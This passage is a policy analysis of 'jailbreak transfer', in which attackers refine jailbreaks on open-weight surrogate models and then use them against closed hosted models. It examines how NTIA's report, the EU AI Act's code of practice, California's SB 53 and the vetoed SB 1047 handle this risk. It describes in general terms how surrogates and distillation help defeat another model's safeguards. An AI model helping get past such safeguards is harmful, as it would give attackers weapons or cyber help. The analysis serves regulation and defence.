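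A four-by-four grid then matches each combination of answers to possible responses: do nothing, restrict certain classes of open weights and access to closed models, restrict materials, or put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models. For instance, if someone with a master's degree could make the weapon using legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

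Jailbreak transfer could change a model's rating on the knowledge indicator without anyone noticing the cause. Suppose a hosted model could guide an average adult through the work but reliably refuses, and a new open model then makes the hosted model easy to jailbreak. Evaluators who retested the hosted model might move it from the doctorate column to the average-adult column. The template has no place to record that another company's release caused the change, so officials might tighten access to the hosted model without restricting the next open model that works well as a surrogate for developing jailbreaks.

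This omission may not mean much, because NTIA says that the template only illustrates how decisions might work and that subject experts should write the real ones. It also recommends a portfolio of risk cases that includes unlikely risks, with indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each case. Transfer would fit that format. One indicator could be how much more often attacks succeed on leading hosted models when testers have the new weights than when they have only query access. But NTIA did not propose this, and its recommendations would not require any developer or agency to measure it.

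### What NTIA concluded

NTIA considered three broad policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them and preparing to respond, or accepting and even promoting openness. It chose monitoring, with some support for openness. It judged that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government let developers publish weights for now but keep the option of restricting some future models.

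This conclusion doesn't depend on any view about whether jailbreaks transfer. NTIA thought models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the benefits, overall or in any area it examined, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted open weights, because restrictions would heavily burden open development and cut off the research that might settle the question.

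NTIA puts a lot of emphasis on the research benefits of open models, and several of these are directly relevant to jailbreaks. Open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals study safety without developing their own model, so more people can look for weaknesses and work on fixes. NTIA also argues that when outside auditors examine an open model, other developers can learn which weaknesses to avoid in their future models.

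In both that last benefit and jailbreak transfer, someone learns about a weakness from one company's open model and applies the lesson to another company's model. NTIA lists defenders' use of this knowledge among the benefits of openness and mentions attackers' use of it in the public-safety chapter. It asks whether open weights help safety research more than misuse, and leaves the question open. Its recommendations call for more research on open models, but not for research on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from this kind of knowledge.

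NTIA's approach has a reasonable defence. It advises officials to consider whether they could deal with a risk better downstream than by restricting weights. When a jailbreak transfers to a closed model, the provider hosting that model is well placed to respond, since it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and retrain the model. NTIA says that the protections available to closed models might turn out to be significant. If so, a rule on releases would burden open developers to solve a problem that others could handle more easily. I doubt anyone could have settled this in 2024, and later experiments with layered filters have had mixed results. But this defence is an argument for choosing a different remedy once the risk is known, and officials would still need to measure transfer to know whether the downstream protections were working.

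### Federal policy since the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned NTIA's report and defined its scope, on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not address the report's arguments about open weights. Three days later he issued a new order that called for a review of the actions agencies had taken under the old one and for a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI.

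The White House published that plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It is much more favourable to open models than NTIA had been. It says that they help start-ups, academic researchers and organisations that can't send sensitive data to outside companies, and that they could become global standards in some fields. It leaves the decision to release a model to the developer, and says the government should create a supportive environment. It also gives NTIA the new job of bringing companies and others together to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The passage on open models does not mention transfer. Elsewhere the plan calls for research on making AI systems robust to adversarial attack, which could cover transfer, but it does not connect the two.

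By late 2026, concern in Congress had shifted to Chinese open models. In November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on the use of these models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. Its five main findings concern the spread of Chinese models, their low cost, their developers' use of capabilities extracted from American models, China's strategy of encouraging dependence, and security risks that ordinary evaluations may miss (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). As the committees state them, none of these findings is about using an open model to attack a closed one.

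The extraction finding does bear on transfer. The chairs say that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and copy their abilities. The committees treat this form of distillation as theft. In the experiments on open models, distillation made surrogates more like their targets, and jailbreaks then transferred better. If the same holds for closed targets, a Chinese open model trained on an American model's answers may be unusually useful for developing attacks on the American one.

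The report's main cyber example concerns direct misuse. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Attackers now have much less reason to jailbreak a closed model for that kind of work, but they still have a reason to do so wherever closed models are more capable.

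The committees also examined whether American companies have an alternative to expensive closed models at home and cheap open ones from China, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the two chairs want a national effort to build American models that businesses can download and adapt. That could reduce dependence on China but make jailbreaks transfer more easily. If the companies that run the leading hosted models also published the new open ones, the open and hosted models might share data, training methods and even a base model, which would give attackers a very close surrogate for the hosted models.

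## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union has gone further than NTIA. Article 55 of its AI Act legally requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, from writing a risk-management framework to reporting serious incidents. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the code an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

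The chapter, its glossary and its four appendices do not mention attacks on another provider's model. But several passages are broad enough to cover such attacks, and a few of those impose duties. Whether those duties apply to such attacks depends largely on how a company or regulator reads the general wording.

### Which models need a risk assessment

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission explained in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks.

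Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

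The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Many useful surrogates fall well below that. One that worked against Gemini 3 Pro in one of the 2026 experiments had only 14 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh of the threshold.

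The Act's exemption for open-source models does not change who must assess misuse. Under the transparency chapter reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), Article 53(2) excuses providers of qualifying open-source models from the documentation measures unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of small models have no duty to assess misuse, whether the model is open or closed, and providers of large open models with systemic risk get no exemption. The developer of a small open model that works well as a surrogate must therefore address copyright and summarise the training data, but need not assess whether the release endangers anyone else's model.

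Earlier drafts made the same distinction. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) both exempted open-source models from the transparency rules unless they posed systemic risk. The third draft expressly limited its safety and security section to models with systemic risk.

The rules for deciding which models face systemic-risk duties may change. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to update it, consider measures of capability, or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption. Any of these changes might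 be sensible for direct misuse, but they would probably leave more of the surrogate models used in transfer attacks outside the rules, since a test of capability doesn't measure how closely a model resembles its target.

### Identifying the risk

Suppose a signatory plans to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, and several other companies host more capable models. Before release, the signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and assess again.

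Under Measure 2.1, a signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines their nature and sources and decides which are systemic. The signatory must also include four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

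These lists don't mention transfer, but that doesn't exclude it, because transfer is a route to harm. If someone jailbreaks a hosted model to get help with a weapon, the harm falls under the first specified risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That phrase doesn't require the help to come from the released model.

A company could object that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas a surrogate model is useful for developing jailbreaks because it resembles the target, so even a fairly weak one might work. On this reading, jailbreak transfer would not count as a systemic risk, and the assessment would exclude it at the first step.

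But Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models" in the plural, not only to those of the model being assessed. A transferred jailbreak is dangerous because of what the hosted model can do, so the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities even if the open model has none. If releasing the open model made the jailbreak possible or easier, the risk also meets Measure 2.1's requirement that it stem from that model. This reading fits the words at least as well as the narrower one, and Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. But they don't address the question directly, and a company that wants to publish has an obvious reason to prefer the narrower reading.

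Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk for signatories to consider. The sources most relevant to jailbreak transfer are under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", a category that includes how a developer makes the model available.

| Wording in Appendix 1.3.3 | Most natural meaning | Does it cover transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| "release and distribution strategies" | Whether the developer publishes the weights or hosts the model | It can, since publication is what gives attackers the surrogate |
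| "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" | How easily someone can strip the released model's safeguards | No, because transfer defeats another model's safeguards |
| "offence-defence balance" | How many people might misuse the model, and with what skill and motivation | Yes, if developing a jailbreak on the model counts as misusing it |
| "vulnerability of the specific environment potentially affected by the model" | Weaknesses in, for example, a social or ecological setting | Only if other companies' models are part of that environment |
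| "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | Models working together or exchanging data | Only loosely, because the attacker carries the prompt from one model to the other |

Release strategy fits transferred jailbreaks better than the last item does. The glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by people other than the signatory, so an attacker practising on downloaded weights is using the model. The last item fits less well because the surrogate and the target need never be in contact, although the glossary makes "AI models" broad enough to include those without systemic risk.

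Two other lists in the appendix add little on jailbreaks that transfer between models. The list of model capabilities includes offensive cyber skills, which might cover a model that writes jailbreaks well, but an attacker can use a model as a surrogate without having it write anything. The list of propensities includes "colluding" and conflict with other AI models, but these concern a model's own behaviour rather than an attacker's use of it.

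A signatory can include jailbreaks that transfer to closed models in its risk assessment. However, the code's appendix describes the items it lists as potential sources of risk, and a signatory could consider its release strategy solely in terms of people misusing the open model itself.

### Scenarios and tests

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk it identifies, and it decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. This may be the most important choice for transfer because later tests depend on the scenarios. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" in getting the most out of the model. Testers therefore have a clear reason to practise on the open model and then attack a hosted one only if at least one scenario describes a group doing that.

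The signatory must also look beyond its own model for information. Measure 3.1 suggests literature reviews, which would quickly find the experiments on transfer, and market analyses, for instance of the "capabilities of other models available on the market". A market analysis would show what an attacker could gain by jailbreaking a hosted model, but not how much the new release would help the attacker do so.

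Measure 3.2 requires tests of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". "Effects" is broad enough to include making another company's model easier to jailbreak. The suggested methods include human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. A signatory could use such a study to compare attackers who have open weights with those who have only query access, which the published experiments do not do. The measure does not specifically call for this comparison.

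Appendix 3.3 is much firmer about safeguards. Signatories must test how well "their safety mitigations" work, including against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and consider whether anyone has already circumvented them. The word "their" limits this duty to the signatory's own safeguards, so it doesn't cover those on a competitor's server. The glossary also says that references to a model generally include versions with few or no safeguards, so the signatory must consider direct misuse of a copy of its open model with the safeguards removed.

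Testing transfer is also difficult in practice, because the developer has to attack a competitor's hosted model, and the competitor might close the testers' accounts. Measure 3.5 partly addresses this. Each signatory must give enough independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of its model, and must not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules. The developer could meet the glossary's test of independence, which concerns financial, operational and management ties and freedom from the signatory's control. But the hosted model's provider sets the selection criteria and need not accept a competitor. It would be easier to use a neutral laboratory with access to both models, but the measure does not require the two companies to arrange this.

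After release, the developer must monitor how the model affects systemic risk. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums and social media for "patterns of use", which might reveal people sharing jailbreaks developed on the model. This would work only if those people said where the jailbreaks came from, so it is likely to catch only careless or boastful attackers.

### Deciding whether to publish

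Under Measure 4.2 of Commitment 4, a signatory may proceed with a release only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. If it had identified jailbreak transfer as part of a systemic risk, and judged the total risk unacceptable, it could not publish the weights. NTIA's recommendations contain no comparable duty.

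The difficulty is how signatories decide which risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires them to set measurable risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". They "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates and other measures, but they can replace the tiers with different criteria only for other risks.

Suppose an open model can give little help with a weapon, and so sits in a low capability tier, but its release would raise a group's chance of jailbreaking a much more capable hosted model from 2% to 10%. A signatory that used only capability tiers would not count this increase, because the open model's own capabilities would be unchanged. A signatory that also estimated risk could count the extra eight percentage points. The code permits both methods, but signatories must also justify how their criteria keep the overall systemic risk acceptable.

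Signatories must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone circumvents or disables safeguards. The wording could in principle cover a competitor's safeguards, but it more naturally refers to those on the model being assessed.

Under the code, each signatory sets its own limits, and companies' practices differ widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes basing how openly a model is released on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

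Appendix 2 also provides a shortcut that could miss jailbreaks that transfer to closed models. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a reference model that has already passed an assessment or was on the market before the chapter appeared. The signatory then avoids some duties, including independent external evaluations. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences. A weaker open model might pass that test and still be a better surrogate for attacking a hosted model, perhaps because it shares more of its training with that model than the reference model does.

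Two other conditions might reveal the problem. The signatory must neither foresee a materially different risk scenario nor know of differences in architecture, affordances or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If the reference model was hosted and the new one would be open, the signatory would find it hard to argue that nothing relevant had changed. But if both were open, a signatory that had never considered transfer would probably not notice the difference.

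### Safeguards and reports

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The developer of an open model therefore cannot rely on filters that a user can leave out. The requirement concerns the safety of the released model, but two of the measures listed as examples could also help against jailbreaks that carry over to closed models.

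One safeguard listed in the code of practice is staged access, for instance by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A developer could use the delay to let providers of hosted models test the new weights and repair weaknesses before attackers get them. Another is "offering tools for other actors to use" against the model's risks. These could include a private set of jailbreaks that transferred in testing, which hosted providers could use to improve their filters. Both would be worth considering, but the code lists them only as examples. A signatory that chose different safeguards would have no duty to warn another provider.

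By the time the model reaches the market, the signatory must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. Those conditions might include a change in how attackers use the model, if the signatory anticipated it.

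Measure 7.5 comes closest to requiring information about transfer. The report must help the AI Office understand whether releasing or using the model will cause "material changes in the systemic risk landscape". These changes must matter for risk assessment or mitigation under the chapter, but the wording does not limit them to the signatory's own products. If a release made several hosted models much easier to jailbreak, there would be a strong case that the landscape had changed for their providers. The measure's examples cover advances in training and architecture, as well as information about how well mitigations work, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for humans to read.

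Even on this reading, the duty covers only information the AI Office needs, and doesn't clearly require the signatory to run new experiments to find it. The report goes to the regulator, not to the companies whose models are at risk. If the AI Office agrees, a signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version containing the landscape information without delay. For open weights, even an on-time report may arrive too late to prevent harm.

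Incident reporting has wider wording. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must report certain harms if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" them. The deadlines run from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other listed harms, such as serious damage to health or property.

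If attackers used an open model to develop a jailbreak, and the hosted model then helped them cause one of these harms, the open model was at least indirectly involved, so its developer would arguably have to report the incident. The hosted model's provider would also have to report it and describe the inputs, the failed safeguards and the chain of events.

Awareness is the weak point, since both companies may be unable to tell that the open model was involved. Signatories must review sources such as police reports, news and research papers, so they could discover the connection later. But they needn't report a jailbreak that causes none of the listed harms, even if it works on every hosted model.

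### What the attacked provider must do

The code is much clearer about the company whose model is attacked. If that company is a signatory and its model has systemic risk, its safeguards must withstand jailbreaking. Testers must consider how the model could fail against realistic attackers, some of whom will have open-weight surrogates. Under Appendix 3.3, they must also consider the "probability that the effectiveness of their mitigations will change in the future", which could include the effect of a competitor's next release.

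Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its risk-management framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined. One example is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". A new open model could have this effect on a hosted model if jailbreaks developed on it transfer well. The duty applies whatever the cause, so the hosted model's provider must respond even if another company released the open model.

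A release would trigger this duty only if it gave the hosted provider reasonable grounds to expect a material loss of protection. A model that is a poor surrogate for the hosted one would not give such grounds. If the provider had tested the new weights and found that its filters still worked, it would have a good reason to leave its framework unchanged.

If the tests materially undermined the case for acceptable risk, the provider would have to update its report to the AI Office. If the risk was no longer acceptable, the provider would also have to improve its safeguards, and if that didn't fix the problem, it might have to restrict or withdraw the hosted model. An open release could therefore force another company to withdraw its product while the open model stayed available.

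In practice, the code leaves most of the work of defending against transferred jailbreaks to the provider of the attacked model. This may be reasonable if that provider is better placed to respond, but it results from rules that make each signatory responsible for its own model. The chapter does not discuss whether the developer of the open-weight model used to find the jailbreak should share the work. It also does not require that developer to give advance notice of a release, so the closed model's provider may have to start testing on the same day as the attackers.

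The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that hosts a smaller model has no duty under it to test whether attacks developed on open models defeat its safeguards, although the potential harm is usually lower.

### The exemption for weaker models

The code explicitly lets one company's open release change another company's duties in one place. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters the public can download. The duty also ends once the developer publishes the model's weights.

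A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is available for free, so expensive security would prevent little additional harm. This reasoning resembles NTIA's condition that a risk must exceed the risk from models people can already download. It also implies that an open release can permanently reduce the benefit of keeping weaker models secret.

The exemption covers only security against theft and unauthorised access. It does not mean that open releases are safe, or that a developer may publish a model because a better one is already available. A signatory with a weaker model still has to identify the model's risks, test it, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office.

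The code compares models by capability, which is the wrong basis for judging whether jailbreaks will transfer. Suppose a company hosts two models that share much of their training, and the weaker one is less capable than another developer's open model. The code lets the company drop the Commitment 6 protections for the weaker model. But anyone who stole it might have a much better surrogate for the stronger model than any open model. Experiments on open models suggest that this kind of similarity can matter more than capability or size. The company would still have a commercial reason to protect the weaker model, and the stronger one would remain covered if no downloadable model surpassed it.

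### Who has signed

Signatories that have published open-weight models include Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission also lists Anthropic and Amazon, among others. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory may publish small models and host large ones, so the chapter does not necessarily cover every model it releases.

Some of the most important open-weight developers have not signed the code, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, but it must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025). Companies that have not signed can show compliance by other means, but they have not promised to follow the code's measures on scenarios, release decisions or landscape changes. Alibaba's signature would make little difference for a small model such as Qwen2.5-14B, because the model's training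 compute is probably below the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The systemic-risk duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

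The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

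Since then, public attention has focused on AI agents that caused harm themselves. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The reported questions do not concern jailbreaks developed on other companies' open models.

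A recall would be far less effective for an open model than for a hosted one, because attackers could still use downloaded copies just as well to develop jailbreaks that transfer to closed models. Regulators would therefore need to address transfer mainly before release, when the developer can still change its plans.

The AI Office may not be able to examine many such cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that about 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and ask the EU to develop the capacity to check them. Transfer would be especially hard to check, because a developer that left it out of the report might have tested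 for it and found nothing, or might never have tested for it.

A hosted provider whose safeguards fail because of a competitor's open weights may also struggle to raise the problem. The European Commission has opened a complaint tool for infringements by AI system providers under the AI Office's supervision, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model to complain about that model's provider. The attacked provider doesn't clearly fit either channel, though it could still contact the Office.

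Recent amendments to the Act deal with other matters. The AI Omnibus package postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and banned systems that generate certain sexual content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was under negotiation, explains that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

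The AI Office could give transfer more weight without another amendment. When signatories compile their initial list of risks, Measure 2.1 requires them to consider relevant information that the Office sends or publishes, along with information from its scientific panel and from outside initiatives it endorses for this purpose, which could include the international network of AI safety institutes. A short notice that jailbreaks can transfer, with advice on when to test for this, would make it much harder for a signatory to leave the effect out of its scenarios, though it would not apply to smaller models below the threshold.

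## US state laws tie duties to the developer's own model

Binding American rules on the most powerful AI models come from the states. California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, New York signed its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws mainly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, publish the results and report serious incidents.

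Almost all of these duties concern the developer's own models, but California and New York define catastrophic risk more broadly. As the definition is worded, a company that publishes weights could contribute to a catastrophe that happens through someone else's hosted model.

### Which models California covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face civil penalties.

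The computing threshold leaves out many useful surrogates. By the same rule of thumb as for the EU's threshold, training Qwen2.5-14B took around one sixty-seventh of the computing needed to reach California's. A 120-billion-parameter model, the size of gpt-oss-120B, would reach only about an eighth if trained on the same 18 trillion tokens. A model that used all its parameters for every token would need about 930 billion of them to cross the threshold with that much text. So both surrogates in the 2026 experiments on newer hosted models probably fall outside the law.

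More open models will exceed the compute threshold as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at only a handful in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Small surrogate models will remain below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left that risk to future legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but the updates are meant to keep the definitions focused on frontier models.

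The exception is the whistleblower chapter of SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", with no computing threshold. It protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such a developer planned to publish a small model, and one of these employees had good reason to think it would help attackers get weapons advice out of a rival's chatbot, the employee might be protected from retaliation for warning the state attorney general. The developer would still have no duty under SB 53 to assess the small model.

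### Publishing weights is deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights allows all four, so it counts as deployment. The law has no exemption for open models.

The definition excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. This could matter for a staged release, in which a developer gives the weights to rival hosts a few weeks early so that they can test their own safeguards. The exclusion should apply if the main purpose is to evaluate what the new model makes possible, but it may not if the main purpose is to evaluate the rivals' models. In that case, the developer would have to publish its transparency report by the time it shares the weights, which would be inconvenient but should not prevent the staged release.

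A person who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used. But the original developer made the model available for modification, so a risk from modified copies can still be a risk of its deployment.

### Can the harm come from another company's model?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying "a frontier model", will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident involving a frontier model" that does one of three things:

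- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition uses "a frontier model" twice, once for the model the developer deploys and once for the model in the incident, and does not require them to be the same model. The drafters wrote "its frontier models" elsewhere, for instance in the rules on misleading statements and incident reports, so they knew how to limit a provision to the developer's own products. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. On this reading, a developer that publishes a surrogate can materially contribute to a catastrophe in which a rival's jailbroken model gives the expert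 assistance.

Most people would probably first read both phrases as referring to one model, which is the narrower reading. The legislature's findings give it some support because they describe the danger as advanced systems having dangerous capabilities, which a surrogate doesn't need. I think the wider reading fits the words better, but nothing in SB 53 shows that the drafters had jailbreak transfer in mind.

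Even the wider reading applies only if the surrogate and the hosted model are both above 10^26 operations. A jailbroken model that coaches someone through making a nerve agent fits the weapons item, but one that helps a human hacker probably doesn't fit the cyberattack item if the hacker directs the work, however much damage results. Saying that a jailbroken model "evades" control is also a stretch, because the user defeats the developer's safeguards and the model does what the user wants.

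One of SB 53's three exclusions from catastrophic risk covers risks from information that a model outputs, if the public can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". So a company can't dismiss a risk on the grounds that other AI models already give the same information. SB 53 thus avoids the mistake of including jailbroken closed models in the baseline.

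The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute". This could apply to transfer because a hosted model is software, although the attacker uses the two models in sequence instead of combining them in a product. The exclusion settles little, because it repeats the test in the main definition. If anything, it supports the wider reading, since it implies that harm involving other software counts when the frontier model contributed materially.

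### What "materially contribute" might mean

SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. One approach is to ask whether the attacker would have failed without the release. In the invented example, releasing the first open model of its kind raised a group's chance of success from 2% to 10%. Eight of those ten percentage points came from the release, so if the group succeeded, there would be a four in five chance that it owed its success to the release. For the similar later model, which raised the chance from 10% to 11%, the figure would be only one in eleven.

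A court could instead consider which model the attacker actually used. If the group developed its jailbreak on the later model, that model contributed to the attack even though an older one would probably have worked nearly as well. This approach would include some releases that would be excluded under a marginal-risk test. It also depends on evidence about the attacker's methods, which both companies may lack.

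The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" adds another condition. Foreseeability is generally no longer hard to show, because researchers demonstrated transfer in 2023 and NTIA described it a year later. Materiality is harder to establish because the experiments rarely measure how much open weights help an attacker beyond query access, and a developer could fairly cite those in which query-only attacks did better.

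SB 53 does not make a developer liable for a catastrophe, which limits the stakes of this dispute. A large developer pays a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The causal wording therefore determines what those documents and reports must cover. Lawsuits under other laws remain possible because SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies.

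### Where transfer drops out of the assessment

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Of the ten topics the framework must cover, the most important for testing is how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer then applies mitigations based on those assessments, and reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy.

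SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is wide enough to include jailbreaks that transfer to closed models. But the assessment can easily miss them because it starts from the capabilities of the developer's own model, which reveal little about its value as a surrogate for attacking other models. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks". That wording is broader, so an outside evaluator could test transfer under it, but SB 53 does not require the developer to ask for such a test.

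The developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model" and their results. If the framework doesn't include a transfer test, the report will have no transfer result to summarise. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions.

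SB 53 can't block a release by itself, but it makes a developer's commitments in its own framework binding. If a company's framework promised to test jailbreaks against leading hosted models and to delay release if too many worked, ignoring that promise would violate the law.

The ban on misleading statements has a similar effect. It covers statements about risk from the developer's own models and about "its management of catastrophic risk". A company that found strong transfer in testing could violate the ban by telling the public that its release posed no catastrophic risk, while a company that never ran the test could legally say the same thing if it believed it in good faith and the belief was reasonable. Unfortunately, both provisions make it legally safer to promise little and test little.

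### What SB 1047 would have done

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Senate Bill 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. It would have prohibited developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

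The bill made developers responsible for the original model and its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, modified copies and copies combined with other software. Responsibility passed to someone else only if that person spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used a large amount of computation. A rival's hosted model would not normally be a derivative unless the rival had built it on the open weights.

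SB 1047's rule on combined software came much closer to covering transferred jailbreaks. It excluded harm from a model combined with other software, expressly including other models, unless the covered model materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. A transferred jailbreak arguably meets that test. A hosted model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon can't, in practice, help make one until a jailbreak developed on the surrogate gets past its refusals. The surrogate's developer would reply that the hosted model had the ability all along and that the jailbreak only removed a restraint. SB 53 kept the general idea but dropped the reference to other models, so the argument that the test covers transferred jailbreaks is now harder to make from the text.

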